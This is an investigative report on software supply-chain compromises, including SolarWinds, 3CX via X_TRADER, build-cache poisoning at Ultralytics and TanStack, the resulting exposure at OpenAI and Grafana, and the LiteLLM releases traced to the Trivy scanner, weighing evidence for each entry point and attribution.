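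US government documents describe what the same attackers did to other victims. CISA found that some intrusions with similar methods had begun with password guessing or password spraying. A joint advisory by the FBI, DHS and CISA describes a separate incident in which the attackers used a zero-day in a VPN appliance, a device that lets employees connect to a company's network from outside. MITRE's *SolarWinds Compromise* adds targeted phishing. The group had therefore used all three of the methods on SolarWinds' list, so its record elsewhere does little to show which one it used against SolarWinds, and only evidence from the company's own systems could settle that.

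SolarWinds' published findings therefore do not establish when or how the intruders first gained access, so they do not identify the weak point. They also do not establish what the intruders took. SolarWinds found signs that the intruders had gathered files it believed contained source code, but it could not determine what was in them.

The number of victims is also an estimate. Up to 18,000 customers downloaded an affected version, but SolarWinds believes the attackers hacked fewer than 100. Some customers never installed the update, and others ran it on servers without internet access. For the remaining customers, SolarWinds relied on a sample of DNS data (records of computers looking up internet addresses), because SUNBURST had to look up the attackers' server before it could take commands. In WHYY's *A ‘worst nightmare’ cyberattack*, the company's chief executive says the exact number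 is unknown.

More is known about who the intruders were than about how they got in. In January 2021, SolarWinds had not independently verified their identity, and CrowdStrike declined to name a known group. A note added to FireEye's report in May 2022 attributed the attack to APT29, a group widely linked to Russia's foreign intelligence service, the SVR.

### From a phone program to a trading program

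3CX says it has more than 600,000 customers (Krebs on Security, 2023). In March 2023, security companies began detecting malware on computers running its desktop application. CrowdStrike, SentinelOne and Sophos published warnings on 29 March, and 3CX confirmed the compromise the next day, according to Zero Day's *Updates and Timeline for 3CX and X_Trader Hacks*.

3CX's first explanation was wrong. Its chief executive, Nick Galea, blamed an infected "upstream library", meaning a component that it had taken from someone else. This seemed plausible because researchers had found malicious code in a file named after FFmpeg, a popular multimedia framework. But FFmpeg's developers pointed out that they publish only source code, not compiled files like this one, as TechTarget's *Mandiant: 3CX breach caused by second supply chain attack* recounts. The file's name showed which component the attackers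 had altered, but not where they had done it.

3CX hired Mandiant, an incident response firm owned by Google. In its first findings, which 3CX released on 11 April, Mandiant described malware on 3CX's Windows systems and blamed a North Korean group it calls UNC4736 (RH-ISAC's *Mandiant Initial Analysis of 3CXDesktopApp Supply Chain Attack*). Nine days later Mandiant published the rest of the attack chain, which 3CX summarises in *Mandiant identifies the source of internal network compromise*.

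The intruders had compromised the build environments for both the Windows and macOS versions of the application. Mandiant found that they had reached these environments by collecting credentials and moving from machine to machine. Their earliest trace in 3CX's network was a VPN login with an employee's own credentials. Mandiant traced the intrusion to an installer on that employee's personal computer for X_TRADER, a program for professional futures traders made by Trading Technologies. The installer contained malware that gave the attackers full control of the computer, and they logged in to the VPN two days after the infection.

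The X_TRADER installer came from Trading Technologies' own website, with a valid Trading Technologies signature. Attackers had therefore compromised one vendor's product to reach another vendor. MITRE's *3CX Supply Chain Attack* (2025) calls this the first publicly reported case of one supply-chain compromise triggering another. Similarly, a compromise of the security scanner Trivy led to malicious releases of LiteLLM in March 2026.

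### The evidence that linked the two attacks

Mandiant had to show that the same group was behind both attacks and that the first had made the second possible. To link the attacks to one group, it compared the malicious code in the two programs. According to the security company ReversingLabs, both programs unpacked and ran their hidden code in a similar way, used the tools SigFlip and DAVESHELL, and had the same encryption key and unusual web cookie name.

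The shared use of SigFlip and DAVESHELL is weak evidence of a common attacker, because both are publicly available and two unrelated groups could easily have used them. An identical encryption key is much harder to explain by coincidence, though one group could have copied it from another's malware. 3CX also reported that malware in its network had used a page on Trading Technologies' website to receive commands, which linked the two attacks through the first victim's systems as well as through similar code.

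MITRE describes SigFlip as a tool for adding code to a file without breaking the file's signature. An investigator therefore cannot be certain that a signed Windows program is unchanged since its owner signed it, although that is usually a reasonable starting assumption.

Mandiant relied on the sequence of events at 3CX to conclude that the first attack had caused the second, because shared code could not rule out that the same group had broken into both companies separately. The infected installer was on an employee's computer, the malware could steal passwords, and two days later someone logged in to 3CX with that employee's credentials. Mandiant assessed that the credentials had been stolen, but did not claim to have observed the theft.

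ReversingLabs suggests that the attackers might already have controlled the employee's computer and downloaded X_TRADER to it themselves. That would explain the download, since nobody has said why an employee of a phone software company wanted a discontinued trading program. But the attackers would then have to have broken in earlier in some other, unknown way, and ReversingLabs offers no evidence of this. Mandiant's version is simpler and fits what it found, but knowing the reason for the download would help settle the matter.

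### Where the 3CX trail stops

Trading Technologies objected to Mandiant's description of the case as a supply-chain attack. It told Zero Day that it had no business relationship with 3CX and had retired X_TRADER in April 2020 (*Software Maker 3CX Was Compromised in First-of-its-Kind Threaded Supply-Chain Hack*). The lack of a business relationship matters for legal responsibility but has little bearing on how the attack worked, because users of a download site depend on its owner whether or not they have a contract.

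The attackers signed the malicious version of X_TRADER in November 2021, 19 months after the company had stopped supporting the program. A new signature on a retired product should have been easy to spot, but apparently no one was looking for one. The file stayed on the website until August 2022, and 97 people downloaded it. Symantec later found X_TRADER infections at four other organisations, two of them in the energy sector.

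An earlier warning came in February 2022, when Google's threat researchers found that North Korean hackers had planted code on Trading Technologies' website to attack its visitors. Zero Day concludes that the researchers evidently did not know about the malicious installer on the same site.

How the attackers got into Trading Technologies remains unknown. They may have altered X_TRADER on a build server, as at SolarWinds, or obtained the signing key and altered the program elsewhere. Mandiant told the company about the infected program on 11 April 2023 but had limited insight into this part of the attack because it was not involved in Trading Technologies' own response (Packet Storm's *Another Supply Chain Attack Discovered During 3CX Investigation*). The evidence may no longer exist, since the company, according to a spokesperson, "literally turned off everything that was running it" after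 retiring the program.

If the entry point is the first unauthorised access in the whole chain, Mandiant did not find it for 3CX either. That access happened at Trading Technologies in November 2021 or earlier. Mandiant did establish how the attackers probably got into 3CX, which 3CX needed to know to keep them out.

### Why one investigation found the way in

The most obvious difference is the time between the initial compromise and the warnings, which was at least 23 months at SolarWinds and less than 15 months at 3CX. The 3CX figure is an upper limit, counted from January 2022, because 3CX says only that its employee installed X_TRADER in 2022, and Zero Day reports that Mandiant did not know the exact date. The warnings came in March 2023.

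The attackers at SolarWinds had also removed SUNBURST from the build system in June 2020, six months before anyone told the company about it. FireEye saw the group do similar cleanup at other victims, deleting its tools once it could log in with ordinary credentials. At 3CX, customers' security software exposed the attack within weeks of the malicious release, so the intruders had much less time to remove their traces.

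The first clue inside 3CX, a VPN login under an employee's name, also helped Mandiant by narrowing the search to one person and a few computers, one of which led to X_TRADER. SolarWinds' investigators knew that the intruders had compromised credentials too, but their published findings don't show where the intruders first obtained any of them.

The attackers' working habits may have mattered as much as the quality of either investigation. UNC4736 used the same encryption key in both products and ran part of the second attack through the first victim's website. According to FireEye, the SolarWinds attackers often set up separate servers for each victim and gave them names copied from the victim's own network, which left investigators fewer ways to connect the intrusions. If UNC4736 had been as careful, Mandiant might still have found the VPN login and the infected computer, but it would have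 had more trouble linking the two attacks.

Attacks on open-source packages tend to be discovered much sooner. Vanderlee and Carrera cite the JavaScript package axios, whose malicious versions were removed from npm within three hours of their release in March 2026, so recent logs were more likely to be intact.

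## Ultralytics and TanStack, two poisoned build caches

Many open-source projects build their software in public, so outsiders can examine a bad release without waiting for the vendor. This helped investigators after two similar attacks. In December 2024 an attacker got malicious code into Ultralytics, a Python library for computer vision, and in May 2026 an attacker did the same to TanStack, a family of JavaScript libraries. Both projects used trusted publishing. In each case the attacker planted files in a build cache, and the project's own release job used them.

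### How a proposed change can reach a release

A build job usually starts on an empty machine and downloads the libraries the project needs. To save time on later runs, it can store these files in a build cache. Each cache entry has a key, often computed from the project's list of exact library versions. If the list has not changed, the next job computes the same key and restores the files instead of downloading them again. It does not normally check where they came from. Cache entries are unsigned, as trackr.live's *A Fork PR Poisoned the pnpm Cache Your Release Workflow Trusted* points out, even though they can contain code that runs during the build.

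Anyone with a GitHub account can propose a change to a public GitHub project. They copy the repository (a fork), edit the copy and open a pull request, which asks the maintainers to adopt the edit. Many projects run automated jobs, such as tests, on every pull request before a maintainer has read it. GitHub normally gives these jobs few rights because they run a stranger's code. Any cache entries the jobs save are limited to that pull request, so the project's main branch cannot restore them.

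Some jobs need more permissions, for instance to comment on the pull request. For these, GitHub offers the `pull_request_target` trigger, which starts the job with the project's own permissions. Until June 2026, such a job could also write to the main branch's cache. This did no harm if the job ran only the project's code. But if it fetched and ran the code in the pull request, an outsider could save a malicious entry under the key that the release job would later look up. The release job, which has permission to publish, would restore that entry on its next run, even if the maintainers had rejected the pull request.

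The researcher Adnan Khan publicly described this technique in May 2024, before either of the attacks discussed here. According to trackr.live, bug bounty reports that year showed that it affected the web framework Angular, the documentation site MDN and the blockchain project Hyperledger.

### Two waves of bad Ultralytics releases

Ultralytics makes the YOLO models, which detect objects in images, and publishes a PyPI library for running them. Many other AI tools depend on this library, including, according to the security company Snyk, popular add-ons for the image generator ComfyUI. A bad release could therefore reach people who had never chosen to install Ultralytics.

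On 4 December 2024, a GitHub user opened two strange-looking draft pull requests, according to Wiz's *Ultralytics AI Library Hacked via GitHub for Cryptomining*. The pull requests exploited an automated Ultralytics job that used the risky trigger and copied text from the pull request into its own commands without making it safe. Snyk found that the attacker had hidden instructions in the branch name. Someone had already reported a similar flaw in another Ultralytics repository.

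The next day a developer warned on GitHub that version 8.3.41 installed a cryptocurrency miner, as TechTarget's *Ultralytics YOLO AI model compromised in supply chain attack* reported. Several others confirmed it. Ultralytics then published a release meant to fix the problem, but it was malicious too. Withdrawing a bad release does not empty the build cache, so a project that rebuilds before finding the cause can easily publish the same malicious code again. Wiz suggests that the change probably went unnoticed partly because the project had 11 automated workflows and tens of runs an hour.

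By 7 December, attackers had released four malicious versions in two waves. Schulz, Tracey and colleagues (2024) say in *Ultralytics Python Package Compromise Deploys Cryptominer* that users could download them for more than 12 hours.

| | First wave, from 4 December | Second wave, by 7 December |
|---|---|---|
| Versions | 8.3.41 and 8.3.42 | 8.3.45 and 8.3.46 |
| Provenance attestation | Valid, from the project's usual release job | None |
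| Matching activity in the source repository | Yes | None |
| Explanation | Compromised build job | Leftover publishing token |

The explanations come from PyPI's *Supply-chain attack analysis* (2024), which drew on work by William Woodruff of Trail of Bits. For the first wave, the investigators checked the attestations on PyPI and the entries in Sigstore's transparency log, which showed that the releases came through the project's existing release job and not from someone uploading with a token. The malicious code must therefore have been in the source repository already or have entered during the build, and further investigation traced it to the cache.

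The second wave had no attestations, and no activity in the repository explained the new releases. PyPI concluded that the attacker had uploaded them directly with an old publishing token. The project had switched to trusted publishing but had apparently never revoked the token, which was still available to the build job. An attacker who controlled that job could have copied the token during the first wave.

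Schulz and colleagues, writing on the same day as PyPI, attributed all four releases to the compromised workflow, which is understandable because the same intrusion probably led to both waves. But PyPI's account explains why only two of the releases had attestations. The difference mattered for the repair because cleaning the cache would have prevented more releases through the workflow but left the token usable.

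PyPI concluded that if a project keeps releasing through trusted publishing while an old token sits unused, it probably no longer needs the token. A registry could point this out to the project, and PyPI opened an issue to track the idea. It also advised any project that suffers such an attack to replace all its long-lived secrets, because the attacker has probably copied them.

### Eight hours in TanStack's cache

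TanStack's attacker also began with a pull request. Tanner Linsley published TanStack's *Postmortem* on 11 May 2026, the day of the attack. Its timeline traces the malicious files from the pull request to npm.

| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 10 May, 17:16 | The attacker makes a fork of a TanStack repository and gives it an unrelated name |
| 11 May, about 10:49 | The attacker opens a pull request that claims to simplify part of the build |
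| 11:11 | The attacker adds malicious code to the pull request, and a job that measures the size of the software runs it |
| 11:29 | A 1.1-gigabyte entry appears in the main branch's cache |
| 11:31 | The attacker replaces the proposed change with an empty one, and the pull request closes |
| 19:15 | A maintainer accepts an unrelated fix, which starts the release job |
| 19:20 | npm receives the first malicious versions |
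| 19:26 | npm receives a second set, from another run of the release job |
| About 19:50 | An external researcher reports the attack and names 14 affected packages |
| About 21:00 | A scan of all 295 TanStack packages finds 84 malicious versions of 42 packages |
| 21:30 | TanStack identifies the vulnerable job and the fork, and empties its caches |

The project's ordinary test job never ran on the pull request, because it came from a first-time contributor and no maintainer had approved the run. Jobs with the special trigger do not need this approval. The malicious code carried a false author name, "claude", which TanStack says had no connection with Anthropic's model. By the time anyone looked at the closed pull request, it showed no changed files.

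The cache entry then sat unused for almost eight hours. When a maintainer accepted a harmless fix, the release job restored the entry and ran the malicious code. The code broke the project's tests, so the job skipped its publishing step. But the job had permission to request an identity token for trusted publishing at any point during the run. The malicious code took a token from the machine's memory and used it to upload the packages directly to npm, so the maintainers saw a failed release job while the attacker was publishing in their name.

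Installing one of these versions ran a program that searched the computer for passwords and keys, including those for cloud services, GitHub and npm. If the victim maintained other npm packages, the program tried to infect and republish them too. Removal was slow, because npm does not let maintainers withdraw a version that other packages depend on. TanStack could attach warnings to the malicious versions, but for most of them it had to wait for npm's security team to delete the files.

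### How certain the TanStack trace is

TanStack identified how the attacker had got in about 100 minutes after the external report. The trace starts with npm's publishing record, which listed the project's release job as the source of the uploads. The job had skipped its own publishing step, so other code inside it must have made them. The job had also restored a cache entry that appeared while another job was running a stranger's pull request.

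The link between the pull request and the cache entry is harder to prove because GitHub does not record who creates an entry. According to trackr.live, GitHub's audit log records some cache deletions but not the creation of new entries. GitHub's list of cache entries shows the time and branch, but not the job or person responsible. A malicious entry for the main branch looks just like a legitimate one in that list, so investigators have to match its timestamp against the jobs running at that moment, unless the build machine kept a record of the upload.

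The match was good at TanStack, where the vulnerable job had run the malicious code 18 minutes before the entry appeared. TanStack also found that the code was written to leave files under the exact key that the release job would use. It still listed as an open question whether the vulnerable job had called the caching tool at all, which someone would have to check in the job's log. The explanation was very probably right, but TanStack published it before completing that check. Emptying all its caches that evening was a sensible way to stop further releases, but the post-mortem does not mention keeping a copy of the malicious entry for later study.

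The entry point was the first run of the attacker's code inside the privileged job, at 11:11 at the latest. It may have been earlier. The job had already started when the pull request opened at about 10:49, and TanStack did not know what the pull request originally contained, since the attacker later overwrote it.

TanStack named three weak points and argued that the attack needed all of them: the size-measuring job ran outsiders' code with the special trigger, the release job shared a cache with it, and any code in the release job could obtain a publishing token. The programmer who wrote the size-measuring job had seen some of the danger and had given the untrusted part read-only permissions. But those permissions did not apply to the separate internal credential that GitHub used to save cache entries.

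SafeDep's *Cache Poisoning Through pull_request_target* gives a different account of the last step, in which the attacker stole a GitHub token and used it to publish the packages. The attacker may well have stolen such a token, but the publishing records support TanStack's version. The GitHub Advisory Database's *GHSA-g7cv-rxg3-hmpx* (2026) lists the trusted-publisher identity that npm accepted for the uploads and the two runs of the release job that made them.

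The attack was discovered quickly partly because of luck. TanStack had no alarm for unexpected releases and learned of the attack from outsiders about half an hour after the first malicious versions appeared. TanStack thinks that if the attacker's code had not broken the tests, the packages would have looked more normal and might have stayed unnoticed for hours longer. The attacker had also copied a published script for reading the token from memory, including the comment crediting its source, which made the malicious code easier to recognise. The same script had appeared in an attack on the build tool tj-actions in March 2025.

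### What reached OpenAI

Two of the computers that installed the malicious TanStack packages belonged to OpenAI employees. Weeks earlier, OpenAI had dealt with a similar incident involving Axios, a JavaScript package that many programs use to exchange data over the web.

According to The Hacker News (2026), attackers compromised Axios by taking over a maintainer's npm account and publishing two malicious versions, 1.14.1 and 0.30.4, which installed a backdoor through an added dependency. This did not involve a build cache. Google attributed the attack to a North Korean group it calls UNC1069.

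On 31 March 2026, a job that OpenAI used to sign its macOS applications downloaded and ran version 1.14.1 of Axios. The job had access to the certificate that identifies ChatGPT Desktop, Codex and other programs as genuine OpenAI software. OpenAI's *Our response to the Axios developer tool compromise* (2026) concludes that the attackers probably did not get the certificate, partly because of when the malicious code ran and when the certificate entered the job. OpenAI replaced the certificate anyway and asked macOS users to update by 8 May.

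OpenAI said the root cause was a misconfiguration of its signing job. The job referred to an outside component by a label that could later point to different code, and it accepted new package versions as soon as they appeared. OpenAI could fix both weaknesses, but it did not control the maintainer's npm account, which was the entry point for the whole attack.

OpenAI then began introducing stronger protections, including a minimum age for packages and a tool to check their provenance. The TanStack attack came before the rollout was complete, three days after the deadline for the macOS updates. According to OpenAI's *Our response to the TanStack npm supply chain attack* (2026), the two employees' computers did not yet have the new settings, which would have prevented the download.

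The minimum age was probably the setting that mattered. The researcher reported the TanStack packages within about half an hour, so even a one-day delay would have given OpenAI time to avoid them. A provenance check alone might have accepted them, because they came from the project's real release job. A delay depends on someone else examining new releases in the meantime, as the researcher did here.

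The attackers used the two computers to reach some of OpenAI's internal source code repositories. OpenAI says they took a limited amount of credential material from the repositories and no other information or code. The repositories also contained certificates for signing OpenAI's applications on macOS, Windows and iOS. OpenAI does not say outright that the attackers copied the certificates, but it treated them as exposed and replaced them. It also isolated the affected machines, changed every credential in the affected repositories and hired an unnamed outside forensics firm.

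For the second time in two months, macOS users had to update their OpenAI applications, this time by 12 June. OpenAI delayed revoking the old certificate because revoking it at once might have caused macOS to block people from installing or first opening applications signed with it. Meanwhile, it arranged for new notarizations using the old certificate to be blocked. Notarization is the approval from Apple that macOS looks for by default. A thief could still sign a fake application with the certificate, but macOS would block the application unless the user overrode the warning.

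OpenAI also checked for misuse of its old certificates by reviewing everything Apple had notarized under them, and found nothing unexpected. This is good evidence that nobody had obtained Apple's approval for a fake OpenAI application, but the review could not detect a program that someone had signed without submitting it to Apple. OpenAI checked its published software for unauthorised changes and reported none. It found no evidence that the attackers had reached user data or production systems.

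The monitoring company Grafana Labs was another victim. Its *Post-incident review for TanStack npm supply chain ransom incident* (2026) says that the company's own investigation found the damage limited to its GitHub environment. The company then hired Mandiant for an independent audit and gave the firm access to its log system.

### Accurate provenance on malicious files

trackr.live and the security company Strobes both report that the malicious TanStack packages carried valid provenance. GitHub Advisory Database confirms the main point, that npm accepted them through the project's genuine trusted-publisher link and that nobody had modified the publishing workflow. A user who checked which repository and job had produced a package would have found the expected answer.

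Strobes goes further and says that provenance checkers could not distinguish these packages from legitimate TanStack releases, which is true of checkers that look only at origin. But the contents were easy to tell apart, because the malicious versions had an unfamiliar dependency and a large extra file. The researcher who reported the attack included the dependency in the report, so others could use it to search for affected packages.

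In both cases, the provenance helped investigators locate the altered stage. But it would not have warned users about the first Ultralytics wave or the TanStack packages, because their recorded origin was correct.

Defenders of provenance accept this limit. PyPI considers the Ultralytics investigation a success for attestations, which let its staff and outside researchers study the attack as it happened. It also expects attacks to become less effective once installation tools check a release's provenance against what is expected for the project. Such a check could have stopped the second Ultralytics wave, which had no attestation, but it would have let through the first wave and the TanStack packages.

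trackr.live likewise calls attestations necessary but not sufficient, so users need some other evidence before they install a file. A more detailed check might have caught the TanStack packages. TanStack suggests verifying which step of a job published a release, which would have exposed uploads from a job that had skipped its publishing step. It also complains that trusted publishing has no review of individual releases, and considers returning to short-lived publishing tokens with a manual review.

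An independent rebuild should also have exposed both attacks if it downloaded the libraries afresh, because a rebuild that used the project's cache could have reproduced the attack.

### The fixes that followed

After the Ultralytics attack, PyPI advised projects to avoid both the risky trigger and shared caches when building releases. TanStack was still using both 17 months later. It admitted it had never audited its jobs for the trigger, although the danger was well known.

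TanStack changed the vulnerable job on the evening of the attack. According to Masiero's *After cyberattacks*, it then removed the trigger from its automated jobs, switched off its caches and fixed every outside component to an exact version. It also planned to scan all proposed changes to its jobs for known weaknesses and to require approval from its core maintainers. A proposal to accept pull requests only by invitation was more controversial, because many maintainers start as strangers who send in a small fix.

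TanStack replaced the trigger with `workflow_run`, as GitHub recommends. It lets a second job start after the first has finished, so a project can keep untrusted code away from the job with more rights. But the security company Legit Security had listed `workflow_run` among the dangerous triggers too, in its advice after the Ultralytics attack. If a project must use it, Legit Security recommends treating everything from the earlier job as potentially malicious.

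GitHub made two changes to its platform in June 2026. On 18 June, GitHub (2026) announced that its standard tool for fetching source code would block common ways of loading an outsider's code into a job that uses the risky trigger. A job can still fetch the code by other means, and the change does not cover other triggers, such as a comment on an issue.

The change of 26 June, described in GitHub's *Read-only Actions cache for untrusted triggers* (2026), prevents jobs that outsiders can start from writing to the main branch's cache, though they can still read it. If such a job attempts a write, GitHub logs a warning and the job continues without saving to the cache. This would have stopped the TanStack attacker from leaving files there for the release job, even with TanStack's other mistakes.

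An outsider may still be able to influence a trusted job that can write to the cache, for example through data the job reads. trackr.live also notes that GitHub's announcement does not mention Enterprise Server, the version companies run on their own machines, so those companies need to check whether their version has the same protection. GitHub still does not record who creates a cache entry, so if someone poisons a cache by another route, investigators will again have to identify the culprit from timestamps and whatever the build machine logged.

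## LiteLLM in March 2026, a stolen publishing token traced to a security scanner

LiteLLM is an open-source gateway that lets programs use more than 100 language-model services, including OpenAI's and Anthropic's, through a single interface. It needs a key for each service, so a company that adopts it tends to keep many valuable keys in one place, often next to the credentials for its cloud servers. According to Business Standard, Unit 42 has seen resellers offer stolen access to AI models at a steep discount, and some owners of stolen keys faced millions of dollars in charges before they noticed.

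On 24 March 2026, attackers published two malicious LiteLLM versions on PyPI. LiteLLM's maker, BerriAI, believes the attackers stole its publishing credentials through Trivy, a security scanner in its build pipeline. A criminal group called TeamPCP had altered Trivy five days earlier, after stealing credentials from its maker, Aqua Security. If so, one vendor's compromise led to another's, as in the 3CX case. The evidence for most of this chain is strong, but no published record shows the altered scanner running in LiteLLM's pipeline.

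### An incomplete credential rotation at Aqua Security

Build pipelines often give a scanner access to the project's secrets, so an attacker who alters the scanner can steal secrets from the projects that run it. Aqua Security's *Ongoing Investigation and Continued Remediation* (2026) dates the first theft to late February, when attackers exploited a misconfiguration in the Trivy scanner's automated jobs on GitHub and took a privileged access token. Akamai identifies the misconfiguration as a job with the `pull_request_target` trigger, which also featured in the Ultralytics and TanStack attacks.

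Aqua disclosed the incident on 1 March, replaced its credentials and revoked the old ones. It later found that it had missed some, which left the attackers with access. According to the security advisory, as Mondoo reproduces it, Aqua also did not revoke all the credentials at once. The process took a few days, and an attacker with a token that still worked could have used it to read the new secrets as Aqua created them. The advisory presents this only as a possibility.

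The timeline below uses dates from Aqua, from Datadog's *LiteLLM and Telnyx compromised on PyPI* (2026) and, for the two LiteLLM uploads, from the security company Integrity360.

| Date (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| Late February | Attackers steal an access token from Trivy's automated jobs |
| 1 March | Aqua discloses the theft and begins an incomplete credential rotation |
| 19 March, about 17:43 | Attackers redirect Trivy's version tags to malicious code and start a malicious release, 0.69.4 |
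| 20 March | A worm built on stolen npm tokens begins to spread through JavaScript packages |
| 22 March | Attackers publish malicious Trivy container images and make internal Aqua repositories public |
| 23 March | Attackers alter tools made by the security company Checkmarx |
| 24 March, 10:39 | Attackers publish LiteLLM 1.82.7 |
| 24 March, 10:52 | Attackers publish LiteLLM 1.82.8 |
| 27 March | Attackers publish two malicious versions of Telnyx, a Python package for phone services |

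The tags belonged to Trivy's GitHub Action, a component that runs the scanner in GitHub's automated jobs. Many projects refer to it by version tag, so they fetched the malicious code without changing anything themselves. The malicious code ran before the real scan, which then produced its usual output. The attackers also copied the author, date and description of each original commit (a recorded change to the source code). The forged commits still had two obvious faults: they lacked GitHub's signature, and some were dated 2021 or 2022 although they built on code from March 2026.

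Reports differ on the number of altered tags. Aqua's list of affected components, the formal advisory and Datadog all give 76 of 77, with only version 0.35.0 untouched. A technical passage added to Aqua's page gives 75, which some other reports repeat. 76 is more reliable because it appears in both Aqua's list and the advisory.

The attackers inserted harmful source files into Trivy version 0.69.4 while the release job ran and never saved them in the repository, according to Boost Security's *TeamPCP Compromises LiteLLM*. Homebrew, a popular installer for Mac software, compiles Trivy from the repository and therefore produced a clean copy. An independent rebuild would have revealed the difference, as it would have at SolarWinds.

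Aqua reported that it had contained the attack by 20:38 on 19 March. By its own exposure times, however, users could still get the malicious program until 21:42 and the altered GitHub Action until 05:40 the next morning. The attackers returned on 22 March, while Aqua was bringing in the incident response company Sygnia.

### Thirteen minutes between two versions

The malicious code in LiteLLM 1.82.7 ran only when a program loaded the gateway component. Version 1.82.8 added a file that Python runs every time it starts, so the code could run on any computer with the package installed, even if nobody used LiteLLM there. Both versions searched for passwords, keys and cloud credentials and sent them to a site whose name resembled LiteLLM's.

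According to Trend Micro, a bug in the more aggressive version made the malicious code keep starting copies of itself until the computer crashed. Integrity360 credits researchers at FutureSearch with discovering the attack after one of these crashes. At 11:48 a user posted a public warning on LiteLLM's GitHub page. Without the bug, the theft might have continued unnoticed for much longer, because the attackers had designed the code to run in the background.

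The attackers then tried to bury the warning. Boost Security reconstructed this part of the attack from its own copy of GitHub's public event records. At 12:49, someone using the account of LiteLLM's chief executive, Krrish Dholakia, closed the warning without comment. Other accounts flooded it with remarks such as "Thanks, that helped!", and such remarks made up 293 of the 334 comments that Boost later collected. By 13:01, the intruder had used Dholakia's account to make 70 private BerriAI repositories public. The intruder also overwrote the front pages of 182 of Dholakia's personal repositories, which required Dholakia's own GitHub credentials, not just administrator access to the company's account.

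Published estimates of the exposure window range from 40 minutes to more than five hours. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) says that the releases were live for about 40 minutes from 10:39, until PyPI quarantined the package and blocked further installations. PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) puts the time from upload to quarantine at 2 hours and 32 minutes. Snyk's account, which Red Sky Alliance reposted, gives about three hours.

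PyPI's figure is the best of these, since PyPI carried out the quarantine, and it fits the other evidence. PyPI received its first malware report at about 11:58, 1 hour and 19 minutes after the upload, while a 40-minute window would have closed at 11:19. PyPI also counted over 119,000 downloads of the malicious versions. At the package's usual rate of about 1,700 installations a minute, 40 minutes would allow for only 68,000 installations of all versions combined.

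If PyPI measured the window from the first upload, it closed at about 13:11. The figure of more than five hours comes from LiteLLM's advice to check every installation between 10:39 and 16:00. PyPI had deleted the files by 16:00, so the range is a sensible safety margin, but it doesn't show that the package was available throughout. LiteLLM's published scripts for searching build jobs stop at 12:44 by default, so a user who changed only the date would have missed almost half an hour at the end of the window.

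The figure of 119,000 downloads overstates the number of victims, because one build system can download the same package many times in an hour. Users of LiteLLM's official container image were not affected, because the image specified exact package versions and never fetched the malicious ones. PyPI estimates that 40 to 50% of LiteLLM installations fetched whatever version was newest.

### What connects the releases to Trivy

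The attackers seem to have uploaded both versions directly to PyPI. Boost Security found no matching release tags on GitHub, and LiteLLM confirmed that no malicious code had entered its main source code. CloudSEK, a threat intelligence company, claimed in August that the poisoned build had produced and published the releases. When The Hacker News (2026) asked about the contradiction, CloudSEK replied that its evidence covered the theft of the credential and LiteLLM's covered the credential's use, which were different stages of one attack. That answer is compatible with a direct upload, but it does not support CloudSEK's original claim.

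There is good evidence that TeamPCP attacked both Trivy and LiteLLM. The malicious code in each packed stolen data into an archive with the same unusual name, and the code in LiteLLM contacted a domain that the attackers had used against Checkmarx the day before. The intruder at BerriAI also left the message "teampcp owns BerriAI". An imitator could have copied all of this, but it would have been harder to use the same accounts to post spam. Boost Security identified 123 accounts that had posted spam on the LiteLLM warning, and found 89 of them among the first 100 comments in a similar flood on a Trivy discussion a few days earlier. Many of the accounts were years old and appeared to belong to real developers, so the spammer had probably stolen access to them.

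As in the 3CX case, one group carrying out both attacks does not prove that the first led to the second, so investigators still had to find out where the group got LiteLLM's token.

Several people blamed Trivy on the first day. In *litellm pypi packages compromised, infostealer added*, Coopersmith (2026) told a security mailing list that the attackers appeared to have used the Trivy compromise to reach other packages. In *Popular litellm Python package is the latest victim*, an analysis for the software company JFrog, Korolevski and Polkovnychenko (2026) stated as fact that LiteLLM's pipeline had downloaded and run Trivy 0.69.4. They pointed to LiteLLM's installation script, which used the Linux package tool apt to fetch the newest Trivy version without checking it. The script shows how the malicious version could have entered the pipeline, but it doesn't prove that this happened.

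Boost Security sampled pipeline runs from 19 to 24 March and found that apt had supplied the clean version of Trivy, 0.69.3, in every one. It therefore called the Trivy connection a "working hypothesis" and said other explanations remained possible. It also found that the scanning job had access to more than 230 secrets, including the credentials for publishing on PyPI. The log listed the secrets' names but hid their values. If the malicious version of Trivy ever ran in that job, it could have taken all the credentials the attackers needed.

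The sample does not rule this out. The malicious program was available for 3 hours and 20 minutes on 19 March, and one run during that time would have been enough. Boost Security did not count Linux packages among the altered channels, but Datadog reports that Trivy's release system also distributed the malicious build as Linux packages, including the type apt installs. The logs of LiteLLM's runs in those hours should show which version each run received.

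A developer might instead have run the malicious scanner on their own computer, or another job might have used the altered container image. Boost Security considers a direct download from GitHub or the container image the most likely route if Trivy was the source. If Dholakia's computer was infected, that would explain how the attackers got his personal GitHub credentials. But the scanning job also held GitHub tokens, and if one of them was his, a single theft there would explain both the PyPI upload and the takeover of his account. Boost Security also looked for a pull-request flaw like the one at Ultralytics and found nothing an attacker could have used to steal credentials.

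LiteLLM "believes" that the compromise came from Trivy, but its notice also says that a maintainer's PyPI account may have been compromised. In *Security Townhall Updates*, Dholakia and Jaff (2026) say their "present understanding" is that a malicious Trivy package ran during the scan and read the publishing credentials. They name three weaknesses that would have made this possible: every step of the pipeline shared one environment, that environment held long-lived publishing credentials, and the pipeline did not pin the scanner to a fixed version. LiteLLM could establish all three from its own configuration without knowing whether the malicious scanner had run.

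A LiteLLM maintainer had also blamed Trivy on the discussion site Hacker News, but linked to a page that drew partly on Boost Security's research. The comment is therefore not fully independent confirmation, because the researchers and the company were to some extent citing each other.

PyPI's report, published on 2 April, attributes the releases without qualification to a token exposed through "an exploited Trivy dependency". The report gives no separate evidence that the token was exposed this way. A registry's upload records can show which token was used but not where it was stolen, so PyPI's staff, who worked with LiteLLM's maintainers, may have relied on what the maintainers told them.

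The Trivy explanation is still very likely, but it is an inference from opportunity and timing. The same group had just altered Trivy, which LiteLLM's pipeline installed without a fixed version and ran alongside the stolen credentials. Checkmarx, whose products the group altered the day before the LiteLLM attack, has confirmed that credentials stolen through Trivy gave the attackers access to its repositories. BerriAI hired Mandiant to confirm the source, but in August BerriAI had still not answered The Hacker News' questions about which account its forensic evidence supported.

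LiteLLM almost certainly did not use the altered GitHub Action, though some reports, including Snyk's, say it did. Dholakia and Jaff say the whole pipeline ran on CircleCI, a different build service, and Boost Security found no reference to the Trivy action in LiteLLM's GitHub jobs. The confusion probably arose because the attack on Trivy itself took place on GitHub. Investigators searching LiteLLM's GitHub jobs would be looking in the wrong place.

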